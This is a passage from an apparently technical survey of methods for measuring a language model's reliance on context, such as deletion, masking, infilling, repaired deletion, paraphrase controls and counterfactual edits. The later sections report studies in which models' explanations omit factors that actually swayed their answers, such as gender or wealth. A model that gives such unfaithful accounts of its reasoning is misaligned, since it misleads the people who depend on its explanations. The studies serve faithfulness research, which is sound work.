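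No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly varied discourse damage in a deletion test while holding the removed information constant. The closest is the pronoun experiment by Kajikawa and colleagues, which measured fit to human reading times rather than a reliance score. They propose extending this approach to the order of events and to rhetorical relations, which would cover more of the damage that deletion causes.

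*eTracer* (2026) describes a system that finds the sentences in a source that support or contradict a claim. Shuffling the source's sentences, without retraining the model, lowered its score for detecting contradictions by 21.1%. The model then did about as well as a version that judges each claim-sentence pair separately, so nearly all of the benefit of context seems to have come from how the sentences fit together. However, the figure is for a complete shuffle, and a single deletion does far less damage.

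Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant but Incomplete*, studied programs that shorten prompts by keeping only the pieces that seem most relevant. Such a program may keep a relevant piece but delete the text needed to interpret or use it, a problem they call referential dangling. One program, Beaver, cut contexts to 30% of their length. On questions that require linking two paragraphs, when Beaver kept the paragraph with the answer, it dropped the other one 34–54% of the time, depending on the dataset. When Hu and colleagues put the missing paragraph back and removed at least as much other text, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the affected questions rose by 29 to 34 points.

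These gains seem to come mostly from restored information. For example, one question asks in which county Tim DuBois was born. The shortened text keeps a clear sentence placing Southwest City in McDonald County, but omits the fact that DuBois was born in Southwest City. Hu and colleagues checked 40 cases by hand and found that the omitted paragraph was needed in 38. In 26 of those, it contained the answer string.

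The study shows that strong models cannot always make up for such losses. On affected questions from one of the harder datasets, GPT-5.5 was right 77.5% of the time with the shortened text and 86.3% with both paragraphs. On an easier dataset, having both paragraphs made no difference to its accuracy.

### Matching for length, then for links

The simplest control is to delete random text of the same length. If the sentence under test has a leave-one-out score of 1.4, the experimenter also deletes 50 other sentences of similar length, one at a time, and counts how many have a score at least as high. ICE's formula for the p-value, the probability of doing this well by chance, is:

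p = (1 + number of random deletions that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random deletions)

With 50 random deletions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. An experimenter who tests many sentences needs more deletions or a correction for the number of tests. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also uses random sentences as a baseline. It compares the output from the chosen sentences alone with the output from the remaining text. Randomly chosen sentences did worse than the remaining text.

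Hu and colleagues' experiment shows why this control matters. They trained a small classifier to choose omitted sentences worth restoring. Adding its choices, about two per prompt, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 300 questions by 4.7 points. Adding the same number of random sentences raised it by 2.0 points, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Comparing log-probabilities would probably have been more sensitive, because right-or-wrong scoring detects a change only when an answer flips, and the classifier's choices flipped 32 of the 300 answers.

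Matching for length controls for the text being shorter, but not for broken links. A sentence that introduces the main character may have five pronouns depending on it, while a random sentence of the same length may have none. The experimenter can therefore look for comparison sentences with the same number of later references and connectives depending on them.

Suppose the sentence that scored 1.4 introduces a woman whom the next two sentences call "she". Random sentences of the same length average 0.2, so this one looks exceptional. But other sentences that introduce someone whom two later sentences call "he" or "she" average 1.2, only 0.2 less than this one. (These numbers are invented.)

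Programs can do much of the counting. Kajikawa and colleagues used one that links each mention of a person or thing to its other mentions, with a reported accuracy of 95.7% on a standard test. Hu and colleagues used a simpler rule for long documents. They counted a later mention as dangling if the sentence that first mentioned the same person or thing was gone. All 80 of their shortened documents had at least one dangling mention, and on average 30.5% of a document's surviving sentences contained one. This rule must overcount, because a sentence that repeats someone's full name may be clear without the earlier one.

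Matching should account for how the links break and how far they are from the response, as well as how many break. Losing a referent and gaining a false one can have very different effects, as the example of Joan, John and Charlie showed. Matching can also overcorrect. Sentences that introduce people tend to carry important information, so part of the average of 1.2 may reflect lost facts rather than broken references.

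### Varying content and links separately

A two-by-two design avoids this problem by changing the information and the links independently in the same text. Suppose a model is asked whether a school should keep Marta as its baker, and it originally answers "yes". The sentence under test is about the school's bread. The log-probabilities in this example are invented.

| Content of the tested sentence | Link to Marta | Text the model receives | Log-probability of "yes" |
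|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Intact | Marta has baked the school's bread for ten years. She has won two national prizes. | −0.2 |
| Removed | Intact | Marta has won two national prizes. | −0.5 |
| Kept | Broken | Marta has baked the school's bread for ten years. Someone has won two national prizes. | −1.3 |
| Removed | Broken | She has won two national prizes. | −1.6 |

The text in the last row is the plain deletion. Its leave-one-out score is −0.2 − (−1.6) = 1.4, which an experimenter would usually attribute to the ten years of baking. The other two texts allow a check:

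- Removing the content costs 0.3 when the link is intact (from −0.2 to −0.5) and 0.3 when it is broken (from −1.3 to −1.6).
- Breaking the link costs 1.1 when the content is there (from −0.2 to −1.3) and 1.1 when it is not (from −0.5 to −1.6).

So 0.3 of the 1.4 drop comes from the lost content and 1.1 from the broken links, which means plain deletion overstates the model's reliance on the ten years of baking almost fivefold. The 1.1 combines the effects of changed meaning and unnatural text, which the earlier three-part decomposition separates.

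The effects add up here because each is the same in both conditions. If they differed between conditions, there would be an interaction. Suppose that the text with "Someone" had scored −0.6. Breaking the link would then lower the score by only 0.4 with the sentence about bread present, but still by 1.1 with it deleted. Made separately, the two changes would lower the score by 0.3 and 0.4, which accounts for 0.7 of the total drop of 1.4. The other 0.7 would arise only when both changes were made together. This could happen if the model inferred from the sentence about bread that the prizewinner was Marta, so that the content partly made up for the broken link. There would then be no single correct way to divide the 1.4 between content and link.

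The separate effects can also add up to more than the combined effect. If the text with "Someone" had scored −1.5, the separate effects would be 0.3 and 1.3, which add up to 1.6, while the combined effect would still be 1.4. The model's confidence would already be low without information about who had won the prizes, so also removing the bread would lower the score by only another 0.1.

Interactions in real texts can be large. The Dutch stories that Takmaz and colleagues used also cross two factors: whether the fruit Megan ate matches the later word "apple", and whether the fruit she did not eat matches it. In GEITje, a mismatch in the fruit she ate raised surprisal by 4.9 bits when the other fruit matched and by 12.7 bits when it did not.

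Whether there is an interaction depends partly on the scale. The four log-probabilities in the table correspond to probabilities of 0.82, 0.61, 0.27 and 0.20. Removing the content lowers the probability by 0.21 with the link intact but by only 0.07 with it broken, so the same data now show an interaction. An experimenter should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

### The text that is hard to write

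Three of the four texts are fairly easy to produce. The original and the plain deletion need no rewriting, and the text that loses the content but keeps the link is a repaired deletion. The fourth text is difficult to produce because it must keep the content but break the link.

In the example, "Someone" breaks the link but also suggests that the winner was not Marta. "She" in the plain deletion doesn't suggest this, so the two texts are broken in different ways. Moving the sentence about bread to the end gives "She has won two national prizes. Marta has baked the school's bread for ten years", and most readers will still take "she" to be Marta. Putting "Ines brings the milk" between the two sentences would attach the prizes to Ines, but it adds a new person and a new fact. Shuffling the whole context is easy, but it can break dozens of links, whereas the deletion breaks one.

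A deeper problem is that breaking a link removes part of the text's content. Readers can no longer learn from the text that Marta won the prizes, even though the content of the tested sentence has been kept. In the comprehension check by Kajikawa and colleagues, even the fluent version without recurring names led to a few wrong answers, which points to the same difficulty.

Repairs can also have side effects when no text is missing. In *From Ambiguity to Accuracy*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini replace pronouns and abbreviations in complete passages with the names they stood for, then tested seven small models on the rewritten passages. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions hardly changed, with no gain above 0.3 points. On a multiple-choice reading test, it rose by 0.1 to 7.8 points. On SQuAD, where models write short answers, scores rose by 3 to 40 points. A 40-point rise seems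 too large to be due to pronouns alone, so GPT-4o-mini may have changed the passages in other ways.

A study can guard against this by using the repaired wording in both texts with intact links. The first text in the table would then read "Marta has baked the school's bread for ten years. Marta has won two national prizes." This wording is slightly stiff, but the text differs from the repaired deletion only in the sentence under test. For the text that keeps the content but breaks the links, the experimenter can write several versions with different flaws and check whether they give similar results.

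If no version is acceptable, researchers can still use the other three texts to divide the 1.4 into 0.3 for removing the content and 1.1 for then breaking the link, but they cannot tell whether breaking the link first would give the same division.

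## Is replacing a sentence better than deleting it?

Replacing a sentence is often better than deleting it, but a replacement that keeps the text coherent can bring back information that the experimenter wanted to remove. The passage about John and Charlie shows how the main removal methods differ. The sentence under test is again the one about Charlie's home, and the filler and paraphrase are made up for this example.

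| Removal method | Text the model receives | Who seems to visit San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | John lives in Boston. He sometimes visits San Francisco. | John |
| Placeholder | John lives in Boston. (Sentence removed.) He sometimes visits San Francisco. | Unclear |
| Infilling | John lives in Boston. He works for a bank. He sometimes visits San Francisco. | John |
| Repaired deletion | John lives in Boston. Charlie sometimes visits San Francisco. | Charlie |
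| Paraphrase | John lives in Boston. Charlie's home is in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco. | Charlie |

Only the repaired deletion removes the information about Charlie's home and keeps Charlie as the visitor. It also takes the most work, which may be why simpler methods are more common.

### Masks and placeholders

A mask blanks out text without closing the gap, so the words after it keep their positions. An experimenter can replace each word with a mask token or replace its vector with zeros. A third option, attention masking, leaves the words in the input but stops the model from drawing on them. It sets the attention weights on those words to zero and rescales the other weights to sum to 1.

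Hase and colleagues compared these three methods with plain deletion and with averaging over fillers, explained below. They took BERT and RoBERTa, small language models that had learned by predicting hidden words, and trained them either to judge film reviews or to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how often the models were still right. They took a larger loss of accuracy to mean that the altered text was less like the text the model was trained on.

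Attention masking and the mask token did best. On film reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower with plain deletion than with attention masking, and BERT's was up to 10.5 points lower with zeros than with the mask token. Averaging over fillers was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues recommend attention masking or the mask token for any model that has not been trained on incomplete text.

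The poor result for fillers calls for some caution. The *Supplement to "The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods"* reports a majority verdict over ten random selections of tokens for each text, but only one selection for the fillers, which were much slower. Even when each selection removes 80% of the tokens, about 89% of all tokens survive in at least one of the ten, so the majority verdict could draw on most of the text. Fillers can also lower accuracy by adding misleading content. For example, replacing "a superb film" with "a terrible film" keeps the text natural but will lead the model to the wrong answer.

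The mask token's success is slightly surprising, because the token doesn't appear when a classifier is trained on its task. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, left it out of a similar comparison for that reason. But it appeared constantly in BERT's and RoBERTa's pretraining, which probably helped.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on masked text, for which a mask came to represent "no information at this position". Most chatbots have no such token. They write one token at a time and never learned to read zeros or padding as missing information.

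With a chatbot, an experimenter can write the placeholder in plain words. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had the model itself replace the words that showed a paragraph's sentiment with "REDACTED" or "REMOVED", and counted the redaction as a faithful explanation if the model could then no longer classify the paragraph.

Masks and placeholders estimate what a model would do if it could not read certain words and everything else stayed in place. They typically fail because they don't repair references to the hidden words. If attention masking hides the sentence about Charlie, the model reads about John and then reads "He", just as it does after a deletion. A visible placeholder is somewhat safer because it shows that "He" may refer to someone in the missing sentence. But the placeholder also adds information that can affect the score, since the model may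 answer that it can't tell or treat the text as censored.

### Filling the gap with likely text

Infilling puts other text in the gap, usually text that a language model considers likely there. Any single filler could be unrepresentative, so Kim and colleagues average over many. For a classifier that gives the label y a probability p(y), the average is:

p(y without the word) = sum over all fillers w of q(w) × p(y with w in the gap)

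Here q(w) is the probability that BERT gives the filler w, given the remaining text. A word's score is the log-odds of y for the original text minus the log-odds of this average. Log-odds is another name for the logit scale that ContextCite uses. To save time, Kim and colleagues ignore fillers with a probability below 0.00001.

In one example, a model gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma seem to contribute to the positive rating. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gives 0.457, but BERT assigns "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it hardly affects the weighted average. Across 500 texts, words that people had labelled neutral had an average score of 0.053 with infilling and 0.175 with zeros.

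Harbecke and Alt (2020) proposed nearly the same method in the same year, in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. They imagine a classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece" would change the label because it breaks the grammar, and so would deleting many words that carry no praise. In a negative review, no deletion would change the label, even if the deleted word were strongly negative.

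Infilling and deletion measure different effects. Infilling measures the effect of the original words compared with the words that would usually appear in their place. In an example from Harbecke and Alt, RoBERTa correctly judged "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" to be negative. Deletion gave "forced" little importance, presumably because "condescending" was still there. Infilling gave it a high score because fillers such as "beautiful" and "wonderful" made the model almost certain that the text was positive. The high score could mean that the model relied on "forced", or only that it reacts strongly to "beautiful".

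The scores from infilling and deletion had a correlation of 0.60 for sentence pairs, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judgements of grammar. The two methods measure different things, but these correlations don't show which one measures reliance more accurately.

### Fillers that restore what was removed

A language model that is good at its job will often guess the missing word. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, argue that infilling therefore hides reliance on any word that is easy to predict. Suppose the original word comes back with probability q. If the score is a plain difference in probability, the averaging formula gives:

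score = (1 − q) × (p(y) with the original word − average p(y) with the other fillers)

In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word's score cannot exceed 0.0003, however much the classifier relies on it. "Air" and "balloons" are also easy to guess from the rest of the phrase, so all three words score close to zero. Yet these are the words that contradict the other sentence in the pair, "A group of people prepare cars for racing".

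Janzing and colleagues' example with two inputs that always agree has the same problem, because any realistic replacement for one input has the same value as the other.

BERT's top prediction was the removed word 49% of the time in film reviews, 59% in sentence pairs and 65% in reading-comprehension passages, which were the longest texts. When that prediction was correct, its average probability was 0.81 to 0.86. Pham and colleagues point out that excluding the removed word when averaging over replacements doesn't help much, because the remaining words may all have probabilities near zero.

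Pham and colleagues also explain why infilling had looked so good. Kim and colleagues had judged it by replacing the highest-scoring words with words chosen by BERT and measuring how fast the classifier's confidence fell. Pham and colleagues ran this test on film reviews, along with a version that deletes the words instead. Lower scores are better because they mean confidence fell faster.

| How the test removes the top-ranked words | Ranking by infilling | Ranking by deletion |
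|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Replaces them with BERT's fillers | 0.492 | 0.507 |

Each ranking does best when the test removes words the same way the ranking did. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly recommends comparing explanations under identical perturbations, but this doesn't remove the bias.

Pham and colleagues therefore added tests that avoid this bias, and none gave good evidence that infilling was better. In one, they randomised the last layer of a film-review classifier, which should change the explanation. 71% of word scores changed sign with deletion and 62% with infilling, so the infilling scores depended less on the classifier. The deletion scores also agreed better with words that people had highlighted, though this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

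Fillers helped when many words were missing. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, so fillers had little accuracy to restore. LIME removes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues filled LIME's gaps with BERT's guesses, its word rankings consistently did better in tests that retrained the classifier without the top-ranked words, but they did not agree better with people's highlights. ContextCite also removes about half the text at once, but it removes whole sentences. The remaining sentences are still grammatical, so fillers may help less.

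Later methods have adapted infilling without settling this dispute. *ReAGent* (2024) applies it to models that write text. It repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the context with RoBERTa's predictions, measures the change in the probability of the next token and updates the scores of the replaced tokens. RoBERTa should restore the original less often when this much is missing than when only one word is. Basu and Chakraborty's retrieval infill also makes restoration unlikely, but it scrambles the text.

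*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini to generate replacements that fit the grammar but carry little meaning. This avoids likely fillers, but someone has to decide what counts as neutral. If "okay" replaces "superb" in a film review, the score measures the difference between strong and faint praise.

These experiments replaced words or short concepts. A language model will rarely restore a whole sentence word for word, but it may well restore the content. If the sentence about hoarding copper is missing before "China has stopped stockpiling metals", a natural filler is "China had been buying up metals for years". The filler has to fit the next sentence, so it tends to state what that sentence presupposes. An accommodating reader would infer this content, but infilling writes it into the text. The score will then be low even if the model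 relied heavily on the original sentence.

### Repairing the neighbours first

The estimand of a repaired deletion is the effect of losing what a sentence states while the rest of the text keeps its meaning. In this invented passage, the second sentence is under test:

"The village has one bakery. Lena Vogt bought it in 2019 and closed it after a flood. She therefore lost her regular customers. In May, she opened it again."

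1. Find every expression elsewhere that depends on the second sentence. Here these are "She", "therefore" and "again".
2. Replace each pronoun that would lose its antecedent. "She" becomes "Lena Vogt".
3. Remove or replace connectives that would join the wrong text. "Therefore" goes.
4. Reword the presuppositions. "Opened it again" presupposes that the bakery had been open before. Dropping "again" would suggest that it first opened in May, which is a new claim. "The bakery has been open since May" is compatible with both histories.
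5. Run the model on the full passage with these repairs.
6. Delete the second sentence and run the model again.

The complete repaired text reads, "The village has one bakery. Lena Vogt bought it in 2019 and closed it after a flood. Lena Vogt lost her regular customers. The bakery has been open since May."

Repaired, with the deletion: "The village has one bakery. Lena Vogt lost her regular customers. The bakery has been open since May."

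Each remaining sentence now makes sense by itself, but a reader could take Lena Vogt for a rival shopkeeper whose customers have left for the bakery. Changing the name to "Lena Vogt, the baker" would prevent this misreading but also restore part of the deleted sentence.

An experimenter therefore has to decide which fact to test. If it is the flood, the text can keep Vogt's connection to the bakery. If it is the ownership, there may be no clean way to repair the passage. A simple check is to give the repaired text to someone who has not seen the original and ask about the deleted fact. If they can still work it out, the model can too.

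### What work on decontextualisation offers

Most research on such repairs comes from decontextualisation, the task of rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense alone. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) requires the new sentence to be interpretable without any context and true in exactly the same circumstances as the original was in context. In one example, a Wikipedia sentence begins "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". The rewrite names the Croatia national football team and adds "in the FIFA World Cup".

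The annotators' edits match the kinds of damage that deletion causes. They replaced pronouns and vague descriptions, completed partial names, removed connectives and added phrases that the context had implied. In a sample of 200 sentences, 3.5% needed a connective removed and 7% needed an added phrase that sets the scene for the whole sentence, such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival".

In the training data, 60% of sentences could stand alone after editing and 31% needed no edits. Annotators judged that the other 9% could not be made to stand alone, often because they were part of a story or relied heavily on the sentences just before them. For instance, "The metals' ratios are even greater" depends on a comparison between melting ice and heating water. The share of such sentences is probably higher in other kinds of text, because the researchers left out plot summaries and a pilot study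 found news and literary text much harder than Wikipedia.

The definition of a valid rewrite covers only what makes a sentence true or false. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, "Their best result was reaching the final" implies that it hasn't, but a valid rewrite may lose this implication. It may also lose a coherence relation, because the definition allows removing "therefore". Correctly rewritten sentences can thus lack links that the original text had, which matters if the model relied on one of them.

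Programs can do much of this work. In 2021, two expert judges rated the output of an 11-billion-parameter language model as sufficiently and correctly decontextualised 67.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% for human rewrites. When the model failed, it had usually missed a needed edit, and it seldom invented facts.

*Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (Deng, Chen and Vlachos, 2025) uses general-purpose models, without special training, to rewrite sentences so that they can be understood alone. The model splits the text into short units, roughly clauses and phrases. It picks out the units in a sentence that are unclear alone, finds units elsewhere in the text that clarify them, and rewrites the sentence using them. With GPT-4o, 87.5% of the units marked as unclear did need rewriting, and about 84% of the model's selections contained the context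 needed.

Some of the rewrites add far more than a referent. In one document, the first sentence says that the Statue of Liberty is a colossal neoclassical sculpture and gives its location. The second sentence calls it "The copper statue" and names its designer and builder. The rewritten second sentence gives the statue's name and full location, including the island and harbour. Deleting the first sentence would then remove little beyond "colossal neoclassical sculpture", so a question about the statue's location would get a score near zero. The rewrite also drops the word "copper", which removes a fact that nobody meant to test.

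In another case, the original sentence is about the actor Eileen Davidson leaving a television role in 1988. The rewrite adds "until Davidson's return in 1999", which comes from a later sentence about other actors in the part. Testing that later sentence would again give a misleadingly low score.

Decontextualisation is more demanding than repaired deletion because it prepares a sentence to be understood without any context, whereas repaired deletion removes only one sentence and leaves the others in place. Experimenters who borrow these tools should therefore ask for the smallest edit that fixes the reference, usually a bare name. When Deng and colleagues decontextualised the evidence for questions that combine several facts, a model's score rose from 85.7 to 87.3 out of 100, which is another reason to use the repaired wording in both runs.

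### Removing one fact from a whole passage

Some facts don't have a sentence of their own that could be deleted. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, discuss a question about two applicants for a nursing job. One is "a 54-year-old man", and the next sentence begins with "He". Deleting "man" would leave the applicant's gender in the pronoun, so removing the gender requires rewriting the passage wherever it appears.

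Luo and colleagues use a second language model to rewrite the question. The model under study first answers the original question and explains its answer. The second model lists the concepts in the question, checks which ones the explanation cites as reasons, and rewrites the question without the rest. The first model then answers the rewritten question in a new conversation. The aim is to stop unmentioned concepts from influencing the final answer.

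The researchers chose questions where a planted hint, such as a user's remark about liking one of the options, had changed the model's answer. They then measured the correlation between each concept's effect on the answer and how often the explanation credited that concept. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Much of this gain follows from the design, because a hint that is no longer in the question can't affect the answer.

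To test reliance, one would compare the model's answers before and after the rewrite. A change would suggest that the model had relied on something it did not mention. But the rewrite removes all the unmentioned concepts at once, so finding out which one mattered would take a separate rewrite for each.

The rewriting model can also get references wrong. When it edited questions about social bias, it often mixed up which answer option referred to which person. Luo and colleagues solved this by first renaming the people "Person 1" and "Person 2" throughout.

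A rewrite of a whole passage may change dozens of words unrelated to the fact. The score for the rewritten passage therefore reflects both the loss of the fact and the new wording. A second rewrite that keeps the fact can help separate the two effects.

### Paraphrase as a control

Replacing a sentence with a paraphrase estimates the effect of its wording, because the meaning stays the same. If the output doesn't change, the model may have used the sentence's content, which is present in both texts, or ignored the sentence altogether. A paraphrase alone therefore can't show that the model relies on the content, but it helps when combined with a repaired deletion.

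| Output changes after a paraphrase | Output changes after a repaired deletion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model relied on the content |
| Yes | Yes | The wording matters, and the content may too |
| No | No | The model ignored the sentence or had the content from elsewhere |
| Yes | No | The model reacts to this wording, or the paraphrase changed the meaning |

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how much this control can change a conclusion. They gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, but paraphrasing one sentence while leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%. The 14.9% is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model relied on gender.

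Yang and colleagues conclude that any edit to a text makes incidental changes in wording along with the intended change, so its effect should be compared with the effect of a harmless edit. For that comparison, they ask a language model for a paraphrase that changes nearly the same share of tokens as the edit being tested. They used this method to reanalyse a study that had reported that patients' gender and writing style affected medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase did, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold.

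Some effects survive the control. With the same method, Yang and colleagues found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that changing the setting in which a model was supposedly deployed significantly shifted its decisions in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the questions did so in 10%. The effect of the setting also appeared with the reworded questions, in 31 of 60 comparisons.

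The medical result doesn't prove that gender had no influence. The two edits may have changed different answers for different reasons, even though the totals were similar. Paraphrases can also strongly shift a model's internal representations. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that they sometimes did so more than edits that changed the meaning.

For a deletion test, the more serious limit is that a paraphrase leaves references intact. In the example of Marta, the school's baker, most of the leave-one-out score of 1.4 came from breaking the link between "She" and Marta. Paraphrasing the sentence about bread as "For a decade, Marta has made the school's bread" would preserve that link, so the output might hardly change. An experimenter who used this paraphrase as the only control would then attribute nearly all of the 1.4 to the ten years of baking.

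## What do counterfactual edits measure instead?

A counterfactual edit measures how a model's output changes when an experimenter replaces one fact or concept in a text with another and leaves the rest alone. A deletion test instead measures how the output changes when the experimenter removes a sentence.

An edit can detect reliance that deletion misses. In the earlier passage where John and Charlie both live in Boston, the model used the sentence about Charlie's home to answer that the man with two children lives in Boston, but deleting that sentence gave a leave-one-out score of −0.01.

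Suppose the experimenter changes Charlie's city to Denver instead: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in Denver. He has two children." "He" still means Charlie, and the probability of "Boston" falls from 0.95 to, say, 0.03. The log-probability falls by 3.46, so the model clearly relied on the sentence about Charlie.

The 3.46 is a contrast between two texts, so whatever they share cancels out. Both mention a man called Charlie who lives in some city, and the score therefore doesn't show how much the model depended on that information.

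### The effect of a concept

Researchers often define the effect for a concept, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review, because many different words can express it. Write M(x) for the model's output on text x, and x′ for the same text with one concept changed:

individual effect = M(x′) − M(x)

average effect = mean of M(x′) − M(x) over many pairs of texts

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, illustrate such edits with a short review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Suppose a model predicts 4.1 stars for it. (The predictions here are invented.)

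| Edit | Edited review | Predicted stars | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad food | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2.0 | −2.1 |
| Food not mentioned | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 3.1 | −1.0 |
| Good service | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 4.9 | +0.8 |
| Service not mentioned | Excellent lobster and decor. | 4.8 | +0.7 |

A diner who disliked the lobster could have written many different reviews. Ideally, M(x′) would be the average output over all the reviews this diner might have written after the same evening with worse food, but a single edited text provides only one of them.

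### Human editors and the CEBaB benchmark

People wrote many of the early counterfactual edits by hand. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected such edits around 2020, mainly as extra training data. Automatic editors such as MiCE and Polyjuice followed in 2021.

For CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews from the restaurant site OpenTable. They asked crowd workers to edit the reviews so that the food, service, ambiance or noise was good, bad or unmentioned, and to change nothing else. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then judged each aspect of each text, and five gave the whole text a rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

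With these pairs, researchers can measure a concept's effect on any model that rates reviews, then check whether an explanation method predicts that effect. Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods with a simple baseline that uses no edited text. The baseline finds a real review by someone else with the desired combination of good and bad aspects, then compares the model's output for that review with its output for the original. No published method did better than the baseline on any of three error measures, and only two matched it on at least one.

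### Language models as editors

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, used language models to write the edits. They told ChatGPT which concept to change and which to hold fixed. They also tested matching, which compares the original with an existing text, as the CEBaB baseline does. Their error score is the distance between a method's estimated effect and the effect measured with the human edit, averaged over five sentiment models.

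| Comparison text | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, shown none | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Real review found by a specially trained matching model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Real review with the right aspects (the CEBaB baseline) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the changed aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |

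Averaging over ten texts helped every method. Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than writing edits, but it depends on finding a close match, which ordinary collections seldom contain. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the reviews that the matching model could choose from, its error with one text fell to 0.09, so the model could identify a good match when one was available.

Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for explanations, order-faithfulness. If a method ranks one concept's influence above another's, the first concept's true effect should be larger. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals meet this standard, while any method that relies only on observed texts can fail it. The proof holds only if the edited texts give the right prediction on average, so it doesn't apply when the editor's errors all push the prediction in the same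 direction.

An editor also needs to know what to hold fixed. In one example from Gat and colleagues, a patient describes a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. The cough can cause the sore throat, so its effect on a model's diagnosis can be measured in two ways. Making the cough milder but keeping the sore throat gives the direct effect, while letting the sore throat improve too gives the total effect. When Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 for edits that would give the total effect, it eased the sore throat in one edit and left it painful in another.

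To test whether the model relied on the statement about the cough, it is better to estimate the direct effect, because the total effect also includes the effect of changing the statement about the throat. The wording of the editing instruction determines which effect an experimenter measures. *LIBERTy* (2026), a newer benchmark, therefore compares four prompts for the editor. One names only the intended change, another tells the editor to hold every other concept constant, and the remaining two hold constant only the concepts that could influence the one being changed.

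### Stated and measured influences

Edits can also test whether a model's explanation names what influenced its answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and kept their ages and skills in place, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

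To measure this across many questions, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write the edits. They define a concept's effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the tested model's answers to the edited and original questions, averaged over the edits. They then count how often the model's explanations cite that concept as a reason, and define faithfulness as the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often they are cited.

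On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so this order may not hold. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively.

Individual questions are more informative than these averages. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the question is who is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When Matton and colleagues removed the men's wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently made the models less likely to pick him, and their explanations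 did not reveal this.

Matton and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4o's edits by hand and found errors in 6% of the edits to bias questions and 10% of the edits to medical questions. One error did the same kind of damage as deletion. GPT-4o removed an ultrasound finding, a mass near the ovary, from a patient's history, but the question still began with "This adnexal mass".

### How many words must change to flip the answer?

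Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use edits to judge attribution methods, which rank words by importance. They replace the top-ranked words instead of deleting them, as ERASER's comprehensiveness score does. They assume that a faithful ranking lets an editor change the model's answer by altering fewer words.

They built editors from three language models with 1.4 to 6 billion parameters. Each training example was a text with 5–50% of its tokens masked, followed by its correct label and the full original. The editors thus learned to fill gaps in a way that suits a given label. The test then has four steps:

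1. The attribution method ranks the tokens that led the model to choose its label over its second choice.
2. The experimenter masks the top 10%.
3. The editor receives the masked text with the second-choice label and fills the gaps.
4. If the model's label doesn't change, the experimenter masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

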